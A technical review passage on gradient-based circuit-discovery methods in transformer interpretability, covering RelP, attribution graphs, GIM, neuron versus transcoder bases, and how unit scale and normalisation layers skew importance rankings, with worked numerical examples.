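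The attention rule holds a head's attention weights constant. Queries and keys affect the head's output only through these weights, so the rule gives no credit for effects that pass through queries or keys. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and the rule gives them no credit for this.

Like attribution patching, RelP can estimate patching in either direction. Li and Subramani compute the coefficient on the corrupted prompt to estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation.

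### The half rule and conservation

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is a product such as SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are linear functions of the block's input. With σ(g) frozen, the activation is g · u times a constant.

To see why the product needs its own rule, suppose two units in the layer below have activations a = 2 and b = 1. Let g = a + 2b = 4 and u = a + b = 3. Ignoring the constant, the neuron's activation is gu = 12. By the product rule, its slope is u + g = 7 with respect to a and 2u + g = 10 with respect to b.

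| Unit | Activation × slope | After halving | Exact drop when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 18 |

Conservation means that the attributions in one layer add up to the same total as those in the next. With the half rule, the attributions of a and b add up to the neuron's 12. Without it, they add up to 24, because the product rule counts each unit's effect through g and through u in full. This doubling would recur at every gated block, so a path through three blocks would receive eight times the credit it should. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP at the same time as Jafari's group, prove that the half rule restores conservation.

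Conserved attributions divide a total among units, so a unit's share can differ from the effect of removing it alone. Removing a lowers the neuron's activation by 10, but a's share is only 7, the average of its effect when b is present (10) and when b is absent (4). Conservation is also guaranteed only for activation times coefficient. The RelP formula instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, so the totals need not match, because frozen coefficients don't predict the counterfactual activations exactly.

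Integrated gradients can also conserve totals, but only by averaging over many points. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, it took ten backward passes, while RelP took one.

### How closely RelP matches patching

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. RelP improved on attribution patching most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and less for attention outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP also worked better on the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, where Nanda had found the gradient estimates unreliable.

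A correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. If every RelP score were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. These results therefore support using RelP to rank units, but they don't show that its scores are the right size.

### Subject-verb agreement: the basis and the score

Arora and colleagues used RelP to revisit whether circuits need learned features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They kept the k highest-scoring units and set the rest to their mean activations.

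They also measured completeness, the share of the behaviour that remains when one ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. The ideal value is 0, because a higher value means units outside the circuit can also produce the behaviour.

With integrated gradients as the score, using hidden neurons instead of MLP output coordinates reduced circuit size a hundredfold. These neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed this gap, and circuits of about 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect completeness as well as faithfulness.

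The circuits were smaller partly because the hidden neurons' scores were more spread out and had more extreme values, so fewer units could account for the same total. High-scoring neurons also came from many layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. The smaller size makes sense because each neuron adds a whole vector to the block's output. A circuit can keep that vector by keeping one neuron, but it may need many output coordinates to do the same.

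RelP improved circuits made of hidden neurons, MLP outputs and residual stream coordinates, but it helped only slightly with features trained on MLP outputs and not at all with features trained on the residual stream. If an experiment had used only integrated gradients, part of the advantage it found for features over neurons would therefore have come from the choice of score.

However, a better score may not be enough if the basis is unsuitable. When Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. They followed the setup of Marks and colleagues, so their neurons were probably output coordinates. That choice of neurons may explain much of the disagreement, although the two models also differ greatly in size.

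RelP has less of an advantage for large units. Arora and colleagues tested it on edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, using five tasks from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuit sizes was 0.08 for both RelP and plain EAP, and 0.10 for EAP-IG.

#### Working without a counterfactual

Arora and colleagues also found small neuron circuits when they scored units without a counterfactual prompt, multiplying each activation by its coefficient. The method therefore works for behaviours with no obvious matched prompt, but it also gives credit to units that contribute the same amount on every prompt. They found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and removed them by hand.

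For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

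Circuits of hundreds of neurons are still hard to interpret. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this interpretation by grouping neurons that respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output, then using language models to describe each group.

### Direct effects and attribution graphs

An ordinary backward pass gives each unit a score that combines all of its routes to the output. To isolate the direct effect of one neuron on another, one can also block the gradient at every MLP block between them, which leaves only the routes through the residual stream and attention. When Arora and colleagues scored edges this way, about 100,000 edges between neurons gave over 80% faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Edges scored by total effect did worse.

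Stopping the gradient from passing through other MLP blocks matters less in some uses. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to find candidate neurons, then tests them by intervention. Its main finding, that the circuit becomes sparser, held whether or not the gradient could pass through these blocks.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used direct effects to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces one output on one prompt. Their units are features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph is built in four steps, which the researchers carry out separately for each prompt:

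1. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's reconstruction of it.
2. Add an error node for whatever the reconstruction misses.
3. Hold the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values on this prompt.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on each later feature and on the output logits.

The error nodes matter because the transcoder is imperfect. Without them, even the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same top prediction as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. With the errors added and the other values frozen, the activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the prompt being studied.

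The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up the strengths of all the linear paths from s to t. For example, a source with activation 4 and path weight 0.5 contributes 2. If the other incoming edges contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the target's input before its activation function is 3. This exact sum is possible because the only remaining nonlinearities are in the features themselves. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes these graphs for models that already have transcoders.

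#### What the frozen graph leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects this prediction directly to the earlier "Sally". It omits the crucial step, in which the model finds that token by looking for what followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option without explaining how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

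The graph also omits inactive features by default, although their inactivity may matter. For example, "can't answer" features may be inactive because the model recognises a name. And when the transcoder reconstructs an unusual prompt badly, error nodes can hide most of the computation. This happened with a request for malware written in scrambled letters, and the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal.

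Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph, including indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graph's predictions of whole activation patterns after a change were reasonably close one layer later but became much worse over many layers. The predicted sizes of the changes were especially inaccurate, and the researchers suspect the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. Their case studies also held attention weights fixed during interventions, so those tests couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention.

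### Neurons against transcoder features

In the same work, transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure. But the researchers selected neurons by activation, setting those below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test keeping the gradient-based tracing and replacing only the features with neurons. As with subject-verb agreement, the result of comparing two bases may depend on how one selects the units.

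For a fairer comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block of Gemma 3 4B. This made the model's predictions much worse, so they trained one linear map per block to correct the output. The corrected predictions were closer to the original model's, by KL divergence, than those made with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on predictions.

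The researchers also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Neuron features accounted for more than half of feature activations in late layers of the Gemma 3 models. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. They were less common in early layers, where they made up at most a third.

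Neuron features were also more reproducible. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The pattern was weaker in a dictionary of a million features, where 10,500 of the 22,000 reproducible features matched neurons.

Transcoders have an advantage for narrow concepts. On a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less interpretable over their full activation range. Neurons therefore seem a reasonable default for late layers, while transcoders may be worth training when a circuit depends on early layers or very specific concepts.

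### GIM: keeping the path through attention

RelP and attribution graphs avoid the difficulties of the softmax by holding attention weights constant. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this can discard crucial information. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the path through attention but changes its gradient.

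The problem to solve is a form of backup inside a single head. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.49 each and a third position 0.02. The first two carry the value 1 and the third carries 0, so the output is 0.98. Removing the first position's attention score makes the softmax shift most of the weight to the second position, so the output falls only to 0.96. Removing the first two scores together lowers it to 0.

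The gradient has the same blind spot. Let w_k be the weight on position k, and let g_k be the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the attention score of position j is

w_j × sum over other positions k of w_k · (g_j − g_k)

If two positions affect the metric equally, their difference in the sum is zero. When the metric is the head's output, the slope for the first position in the example is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01.

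GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more equal. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The same formula then gives about 0.04, four times as much.
- It holds the denominators of normalisation layers constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two inputs of a gated MLP.

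Edin and colleagues found softmax backup in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. The modified gradient approximated the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together more closely than the ordinary gradient did.

They then used GIM to score edges on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Averaged over circuit sizes and tasks, its circuits had a faithfulness of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. This measure rewards circuits that do the task better than the full model, so it favours methods that identify and exclude harmful units. GIM was about as good as EAP-IG on the measure that penalises any distance from 1.

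When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on single attention heads, its errors were significantly larger than those of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its error for the five most influential heads was about three times that of attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM had a slightly smaller error but was still worse at identifying the most important heads.

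Zhang and Wang explain that GIM is designed to find edges that make a faithful circuit, while their test measures the effect of patching one head. In the softmax example, removing one score changes the output by only 0.02, so a small estimate is correct for that intervention. GIM is meant to give a larger estimate because it measures the estimated effect of changing several scores together.

Halving can cause errors in the other direction because it assumes that a unit affects both sides of a product equally. If a head changes only the keys, the product is linear in the head's output and the ordinary gradient is already correct, so GIM gives the head half the credit it should have. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for individual components, though removing it made their results worse overall. RelP's half rule makes the same assumption in gated MLP blocks, but Zhang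 and Wang didn't include RelP in their comparison.

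## How the scale and size of units change their rank

Units in a ranking may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. One feature may have larger activations than another only because of a convention in training, and an MLP block contains far more parameters than an attention head. Such differences can change the ranking under some scores but not under others.

### Rescaling a feature

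An autoencoder feature has an encoder, which computes its activation as ReLU(w · x + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder vector d. The feature adds its activation times d to the reconstruction. Suppose the activation is 0.6, d has length 2, and the slope of the metric with respect to the activation is 0.5. Multiplying w and c by 10 and dividing d by 10 raises the activation to 6, but activation times d stays the same, so the model's output doesn't change.

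| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Activation × length of d | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A measure of importance should give the feature the same score before and after the rescaling. Mean activation, maximum activation and the difference of class means fail this test because they grow tenfold. The gradient alone and the linear-probe coefficient also fail, because they shrink tenfold. Ablation effects pass. So do attribution patching, integrated gradients and RelP, which multiply the change in activation by a coefficient that shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. Correlation and firing frequency also pass, so a score can pass without being a good guide to influence.

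The example works because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's neurons, lacks this property, so the scale of their activations is less arbitrary. In the gated neurons of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the scale is arbitrary because one can multiply the weights of the linear factor u by 10 and divide the neuron's down-projection by 10 without changing the output. TopK autoencoders are an exception among autoencoders. They keep only the k largest activations on each token, so enlarging one feature could push another out of the top k and change the output.

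### Why researchers multiply by the decoder norm

The free scale already causes a problem during training. An autoencoder usually learns to reconstruct its input while keeping the sum of its activations small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that training could reduce this sum without making the features sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes the two usual solutions. One resets every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. The other penalises each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector (the decoder norm), instead of the activation alone. A more recent training loss in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also uses this product.

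A feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector gives the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Suppose one feature has activation 6 and a decoder vector of length 0.2, while another has activation 2 and a decoder vector of length 3. Ranking by activation puts the first feature ahead, even though the first adds a vector of length 1.2 and the second adds one of length 6.

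Researchers can also build the decoder norm into the activation after training. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, divides each decoder vector by its length and multiplies the feature's encoder weights and bias by the same amount. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does the same. The raw activation then equals the length of the vector the feature adds, so activations within a layer are on a common scale. They still don't measure influence, because later layers may not use the vector.

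### Depth, first tokens and frequent features

#### Growth with depth

Comparing activations between layers is harder because the magnitude of the residual stream usually grows with depth, as each layer adds to the sum. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this magnitude varies drastically between models and layers. Normalisation layers divide by it, so a vector of magnitude 5 matters much more in a stream of magnitude 10 than in one of magnitude 100. A late feature therefore needs a larger activation to have the same effect as an early one.

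The norm of the residual stream tends to grow across layers, which inflates the activation scores of late features, even after multiplying by the decoder norm. The gradient alone favors early features, because a larger residual stream norm makes the metric less sensitive to an added vector of fixed length. The two biases roughly cancel when activation is multiplied by gradient.

Autoencoders differ in whether their activations include the scale of the layer. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its normalisation method greatly reduces the correlation between the size of the residual stream and the size of the feature activations. *Llama Scope* normalises the stream during training but then folds the scaling factor into the weights. The finished autoencoder can therefore take the original stream as input, which is convenient for interventions, but the activations for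 each layer are again on that layer's own scale.

#### Very large activations

Language models often have enormous activations in a few coordinates, typically at the first token. Suppose a unit has activation 1,000 on the first of 100 tokens and 1 on the rest, so its mean over all positions is about 11. If researchers use this mean as the replacement value in mean ablation, they will replace a typical 1 with 11, and the unit may look important because of the replacement.

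Zero ablation can also give such a unit a high score. Many heads use the first token as an attention sink, directing attention there when they have nothing useful to copy. Removing the large activations that mark this token could disrupt heads throughout the model, whatever the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits for all six of their tasks shared 17 components, including a sink head. This head directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker that opens the text as to the prompt itself.

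Counterfactual patching avoids the problem at the first token. Each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so if both prompts begin with the same token, the activations at that position are identical and patching them has no effect.

#### Frequently firing features

A feature's mean activation is the share of tokens on which it is active multiplied by its average activation on those tokens. A feature that activates at 1 on 90% of tokens has a mean of 0.9, while one that activates at 20 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.2. The first feature ranks higher by mean activation, but the second ranks higher by maximum activation.

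Frequent features can also rank higher because of how a method combines effects across positions. If a feature's effects alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 over 20 tokens, they add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 1. A feature with a single effect of 0.5 would rank above it if the method sums signed effects, but below it if the method sums absolute values.

When features are scored by comparing the original prompt with a counterfactual one, those equally active on both score zero. Li and Subramani scored autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B this way, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score on each example.

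### Why MLP blocks outrank attention heads

An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. By the chain rule, its attribution patching score is therefore the sum of its neurons' scores:

score(block) = sum over neurons i of (a_i' − a_i) · g_i

In GPT-2 small, this sum has 3,072 terms, while the sum for an attention head has 64, one for each coordinate of the head's internal output vector. Suppose each term is randomly +0.001 or −0.001. A sum of n such terms typically has a size of about √n × 0.001, which is 0.055 for the block and 0.008 for the head. The block scores about seven times as high as the head, even though their terms are the same size. If all the terms had the same sign, the block would score 48 times as high.

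The higher score is not an error, because removing the block really does have a larger effect. The problem is that circuit size usually counts the block and the head as one unit each. A ranking can then seem to have found a compact circuit when it has mostly selected the largest pieces of the model. (Weighted edge counts, which allow for partial use of a component, belong with the tests of the criteria.)

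Li and Subramani measured the share of MLP blocks in component circuits. In the Llama 3.2 3B models, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but made up as much as 41% of a circuit when each prompt's circuit contained the top 10% of components. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 98.5% in its instruction-tuned version.

The table averages their results over the six tasks, for components that appear in at least half of a task's prompts.

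| Share of components kept per prompt | Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Gemma 2 2B, RelP | Llama 3.2 3B, EAP-IG | Llama 3.2 3B, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% MLP | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| 10% | 94% | 43% | 34% | 37% |
| 20% | 60% | 37% | 19% | 27% |
| 30% | 37% | 32% | 12% | 19% |

MLP blocks can score well and still make up a smaller percentage of larger circuits, because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of them. A circuit with 30% of the model's 234 components has 70 places, so all 26 MLP blocks would make up 37% of it, which matches the EAP-IG average. At that size, the EAP-IG circuits seem to include almost every MLP block, whatever the task.

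For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, keeping the top 5% gave a circuit made entirely of MLP blocks with EAP-IG and entirely of attention heads with RelP. Researchers who each saw only one of these circuits could reach opposite conclusions about which kind of component performs the task. Size can't fully explain the rankings, because each block is the same size under both scores. Dividing by size would not resolve the disagreement either, since it would change both of a block's scores by the same factor.

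### Normalising by activation, layer or type

#### Dividing by mean activation

Dividing a feature's activation by its average cancels the rescaling in the first example, because both numbers grow tenfold. This assumes that the average reflects only an arbitrary scale, not the feature's importance.

Dividing a feature's activation by its average gives different results depending on which tokens the average includes. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with a value of 5, its average is 0.05 over all tokens and 5 over active tokens. On a token where the feature is active, dividing by the first average gives 100 and dividing by the second gives 1, so averaging over all tokens strongly favours rare features.

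*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also corrects for scale when it sets a training penalty for each feature. It divides the average activity of the most active features by that of the feature being penalized, which keeps the penalty independent of the layer's scale. This ratio grows without limit as a feature becomes inactive, so the method caps the penalty.

Activation times gradient doesn't change when a unit is rescaled, so dividing it by mean activation is a bad idea. If rescaling made the mean ten times larger, the division would make the score ten times smaller. The score would then depend on the unit's scale, which normalisation was supposed to prevent.

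#### Ranking and normalising within a layer

Taking the top few units from each layer is a simple way to stop one layer from dominating, but it assumes that every layer should contribute the same number of units. Ranking heads and MLP blocks separately prevents MLP blocks from filling the circuit. The researcher then has to decide how many of each to include.

Pruning research offers a less rigid method, which divides each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in its layer:

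normalised s_i = s_i / √(s_1² + ... + s_n²)

Molchanov and colleagues normalised scores within each layer in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), and Michel and colleagues did the same for attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). This method assumes that differences in overall score between layers are mostly an artefact. That is reasonable when a layer's scale inflates all its scores, as it does for raw activations. It is harder to justify for ablation effects, which all measure a change in the same metric.

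Suppose two layers have three units each, with the following effects on the logit difference:

| Unit | Effect | After L2 normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, first | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Layer 3, second | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Layer 3, third | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Layer 9, first | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Layer 9, second | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Layer 9, third | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Layer 3's effects are 30 times larger than the other layer's, but normalisation gives the two layers identical scores. A two-unit circuit would therefore keep the first unit of each layer, including one with an effect of 0.03, and leave out a layer 3 unit with an effect of 0.60.

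The method also lowers the scores of units in layers where the effect is spread evenly. If 16 units in a layer each have an effect of 0.5, each gets a normalised score of 0.25. A unit with an effect of 0.05 in a layer where no other unit has any effect gets a score of 1. It would rank above all 16, although its effect is a tenth as large as each of theirs.

#### When normalisation changes nothing

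Dividing every candidate's score by the same number, or subtracting the same number from each, cannot change their order. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalisation of this kind. The method chooses, for each token, the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. It then trains a single autoencoder on the states from the chosen layers. A layer's score is activation times gradient, applied to its whole residual stream vector.

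The researchers then convert the scores to z-scores by subtracting their mean across layers and dividing by their standard deviation. They intend this to stop differences in gradient size between layers from biasing the choice. But the mean and standard deviation are the same for every layer on a given token, so the layer with the highest raw score always has the highest z-score. The choice could change only if they standardised each layer separately, for example using the mean and standard deviation of its own scores over many tokens.

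### Dividing by parameter count: Spectral Circuit Analysis

Another way to adjust for size is to divide a unit's score by its number of parameters. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method that needs no counterfactual prompts. The method looks for directions shared by the gradients of many examples. It takes these gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas attribution patching takes them with respect to activations.

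The method has four steps:

1. Write 100 examples of the task, each in five paraphrases. Compute the gradient of the task's loss for every version and average over the paraphrases.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for each layer's attention heads and one for its MLP matrices. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the 100 gradients. Keep the smallest number of directions that accounts for 95% of the gradients' squared length.
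3. Measure the block's consistency by scaling each gradient to length 1, averaging them and taking the length of the average. The result is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions.
4. For each unit, add up the squares of the entries that belong to its weights in the directions kept, which gives the unit's energy. Divide this by the unit's number of parameters and multiply by the block's consistency.

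score(unit) = consistency(block) × energy(unit) / parameters(unit)

#### What the division does

In GPT-2 small, the method assigns each head its value and output matrices, which together have 98,304 parameters. It treats the two matrices of an MLP block as separate units, each with 2,359,296 parameters, 24 times as many as a head.

The directions kept in step 2 all have length 1, so the energies in a block add up to the number of directions, r. This total is split among twelve heads in an attention block, for an average of r/12 each, and between two matrices in an MLP block, for an average of r/2 each. If r is the same for both blocks, an MLP matrix has on average six times the energy of a head. But it also has 24 times as many parameters, so after dividing energy by parameter count, its score is a quarter of the head's.

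Dividing by parameter count would be appropriate if importance grew in proportion to size, but the typical effect of a sum of random contributions grows only with the square root of the number of terms. The division therefore overcorrects, turning a sixfold advantage for MLP matrices into a fourfold advantage for heads. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found that attention heads had the largest shares at every depth on IOI.

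Spectral Circuit Analysis also ignores differences in gradient size between layers. Multiplying all of a block's gradients by 100 would change neither their main directions nor their consistency, so its units would keep the same scores. This may matter little for weight gradients, because ranking heads by gradient length did about as well as a random order on the first six tasks the researchers report. But the method can't use the overall size of a layer's gradients as evidence that the layer matters.

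#### Results

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. (In a separate test with three random seeds, an average of 9.3 of the top ten did.) The name movers had an average rank of 2.3, compared with 6.3 under EAP-IG.

The rest of the ranking was weaker. Average precision, which is 1 when all the known heads rank above the others, was 0.694. EAP and its variants scored 0.86 to 0.89, and a random order would score about 0.18. The difference came mainly from ranks 15 to 50, where the EAP methods found duplicate token heads and induction heads that Spectral Circuit Analysis missed.

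The researchers also tested rankings by patching more and more of the top heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. In GPT-2 small, Spectral Circuit Analysis did about as well as the EAP methods on nine of twelve tasks and needed more heads on the other three. In Pythia 160M, it did about as well on six of the twelve. These are good results for a method that doesn't use counterfactuals.

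The tests don't show that dividing by parameter count helps. They ranked only attention heads, which all have the same number of parameters, so the division could not affect the order. Testing it would require ranking heads and MLP matrices together, with and without the division.

### How much normalisation can change a selection

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of normalisation directly in *TRAIL-UKB*, although on a different kind of score. They trained a small transformer on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in the medical research database UK Biobank and extracted features with sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they searched for a simple rule that predicts when it is active, such as "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient has also had gastritis".

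The researchers scored each rule with a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between two yes-or-no variables. Positions where the feature is active count in proportion to its activation, while inactive positions count as 1. A feature with large activations therefore gives more weight to active positions. To remove this dependence on scale, they divided the feature's activations by their average over active positions.

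All the rules for one feature share the same divisor, but the division can still change their ranking because it affects only the active positions. Suppose a feature is active at 10 of 1,000 positions, always with the same activation. A broad rule matches all 10 active positions but also 10 inactive ones, while a narrow rule matches 7 active positions and one inactive one.

| Rule | Score if the activation is 10 | Score after normalising to 1 |
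|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Narrow | 0.82 | 0.78 |

With an activation of 10, missing an active position counts ten times as much as a false alarm, which favours the broad rule. Normalisation makes the two errors count equally, and the narrow rule then scores better.

Across 7,167 features, the original and normalised scores of the chosen rules had a rank correlation of 0.985. This seems to suggest that normalisation hardly matters, but 9.5% of the scores changed by more than 0.10. When the researchers ranked the stored candidate rules again, the best rule by the original score was no longer the best for 16.5% of features. (Where several rules had tied for first place, they counted a change only if normalisation displaced all of them.)

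Most of these changes were between rules of similar quality. The new top rule's normalised score was more than 0.01 higher than the old one's for 6.6% of features, and more than 0.05 higher for 1.5%. These percentages are for rules that predict activity, so they don't measure how often normalisation would change a circuit. But two circuit rankings can also be highly correlated overall even when close candidates swap places.

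Normalisation lowered the median score for autoencoder features only from 0.725 to 0.699, but it lowered the median for features defined by random directions from 0.578 to 0.220. Before normalisation, the random features therefore seemed almost as easy to describe as the learned ones, largely because of the scale of their activations.

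## How normalisation layers distort importance scores

The model normalises the residual stream before each component receives it, and again before computing the logits. Removing a unit can change the scale factor used in this normalisation, which changes the contribution of every other unit. Importance scores differ in whether they count that change as part of the removed unit's effect.

### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute

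For a stream vector x, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of x's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned vectors that act on each coordinate separately. (A tiny constant inside σ prevents division by zero.) RMSNorm, which Llama, Gemma and Qwen use, skips the subtraction of the mean. Its divisor is the length of x divided by the square root of the number of coordinates.

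In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out that one can merge μ, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division can't be merged this way because the divisor is different for every input.

The divisor in a normalisation layer depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one unit rescales the contributions of unrelated units. If the removal shortens the stream by 10%, every remaining contribution becomes about 11% larger after normalisation.

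### One removal, three scores

Suppose the stream is (4, 3) and the output is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. The length is 5, so the output is 0.8. One unit contributed (2, 0) to the stream, and there are three ways to score it:

- **Exact removal.** The stream becomes (2, 3), with length √13 ≈ 3.61. The output falls to 0.555, a drop of 0.245.
- **Frozen scale.** The divisor stays at 5, so the output falls to 2/5, a drop of 0.4.
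- **Gradient.** The slope of the output with respect to the first coordinate is 3²/5³ = 0.072. Multiplying by 2 predicts a drop of 0.144.

Activation patching measures the exact drop, which is the effect of removing the unit and letting the model rescale what is left. RelP and other methods that freeze the normalisation denominator estimate the frozen drop, which is the amount of the current output that came from the unit. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which gives the effect of shrinking the unit slightly, and extrapolates it to full removal. This estimate is too low here because the slope rises from 0.072 to 0.192 as the unit disappears.

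The scores can differ in sign as well as size. The table includes two more parts of the same stream. A negative drop means that the output rises.

| Part removed | Exact drop | Drop with frozen scale | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.245 | 0.4 | 0.144 |
| (2, 3) | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.144 |
| (0, 3) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.288 |

The first two parts make up the whole stream. Their frozen scores are equal and sum to the output, 0.8, even though removing the second part would raise the output. Their gradient scores sum to zero. The last part adds nothing to the first coordinate, so its frozen score is zero, but it lowers the output by lengthening the stream.

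For a stream r and a unit that contributes c, the two estimates differ by a simple term:

gradient estimate = frozen score − output × (r · c)/|r|²

The fraction is roughly the unit's share of the stream's squared length. For the first part, this gives 0.4 − 0.8 × 8/25 = 0.144. The subtracted term is small when the output is small or the unit makes up little of the stream. But a small unit's frozen score can still have a large relative error. For a contribution of (0.2, 0), the exact drop is 0.015 and the gradient estimate is 0.014, but the frozen score is 0.04.

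Edin and colleagues freeze the scale in GIM because they regard the rescaling as a form of compensation that makes gradients understate a unit's importance. They tested the freeze by ranking input tokens with and without it, then measuring how much the model's confidence fell after removing the top-ranked tokens. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the score on yes-or-no reading questions was 0.69 with the freeze and 0.36 without it. For Qwen2.5 3B, the score was at least as high without the freeze on all six datasets, but the freeze did better on five of the six under a second measure, based on keeping only the top tokens. Freezing therefore usually helps, but not for every model and test.

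Freezing the normalisation scale when computing importance scores need not affect how the circuit is tested. Arora and colleagues, for example, evaluate their RelP circuits in the original model, where the scale can change.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the frozen score to the last normalisation layer. It measures how far a unit's output c points in the direction d that raises the logit of the answer:

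direct logit attribution = (c · d)/S

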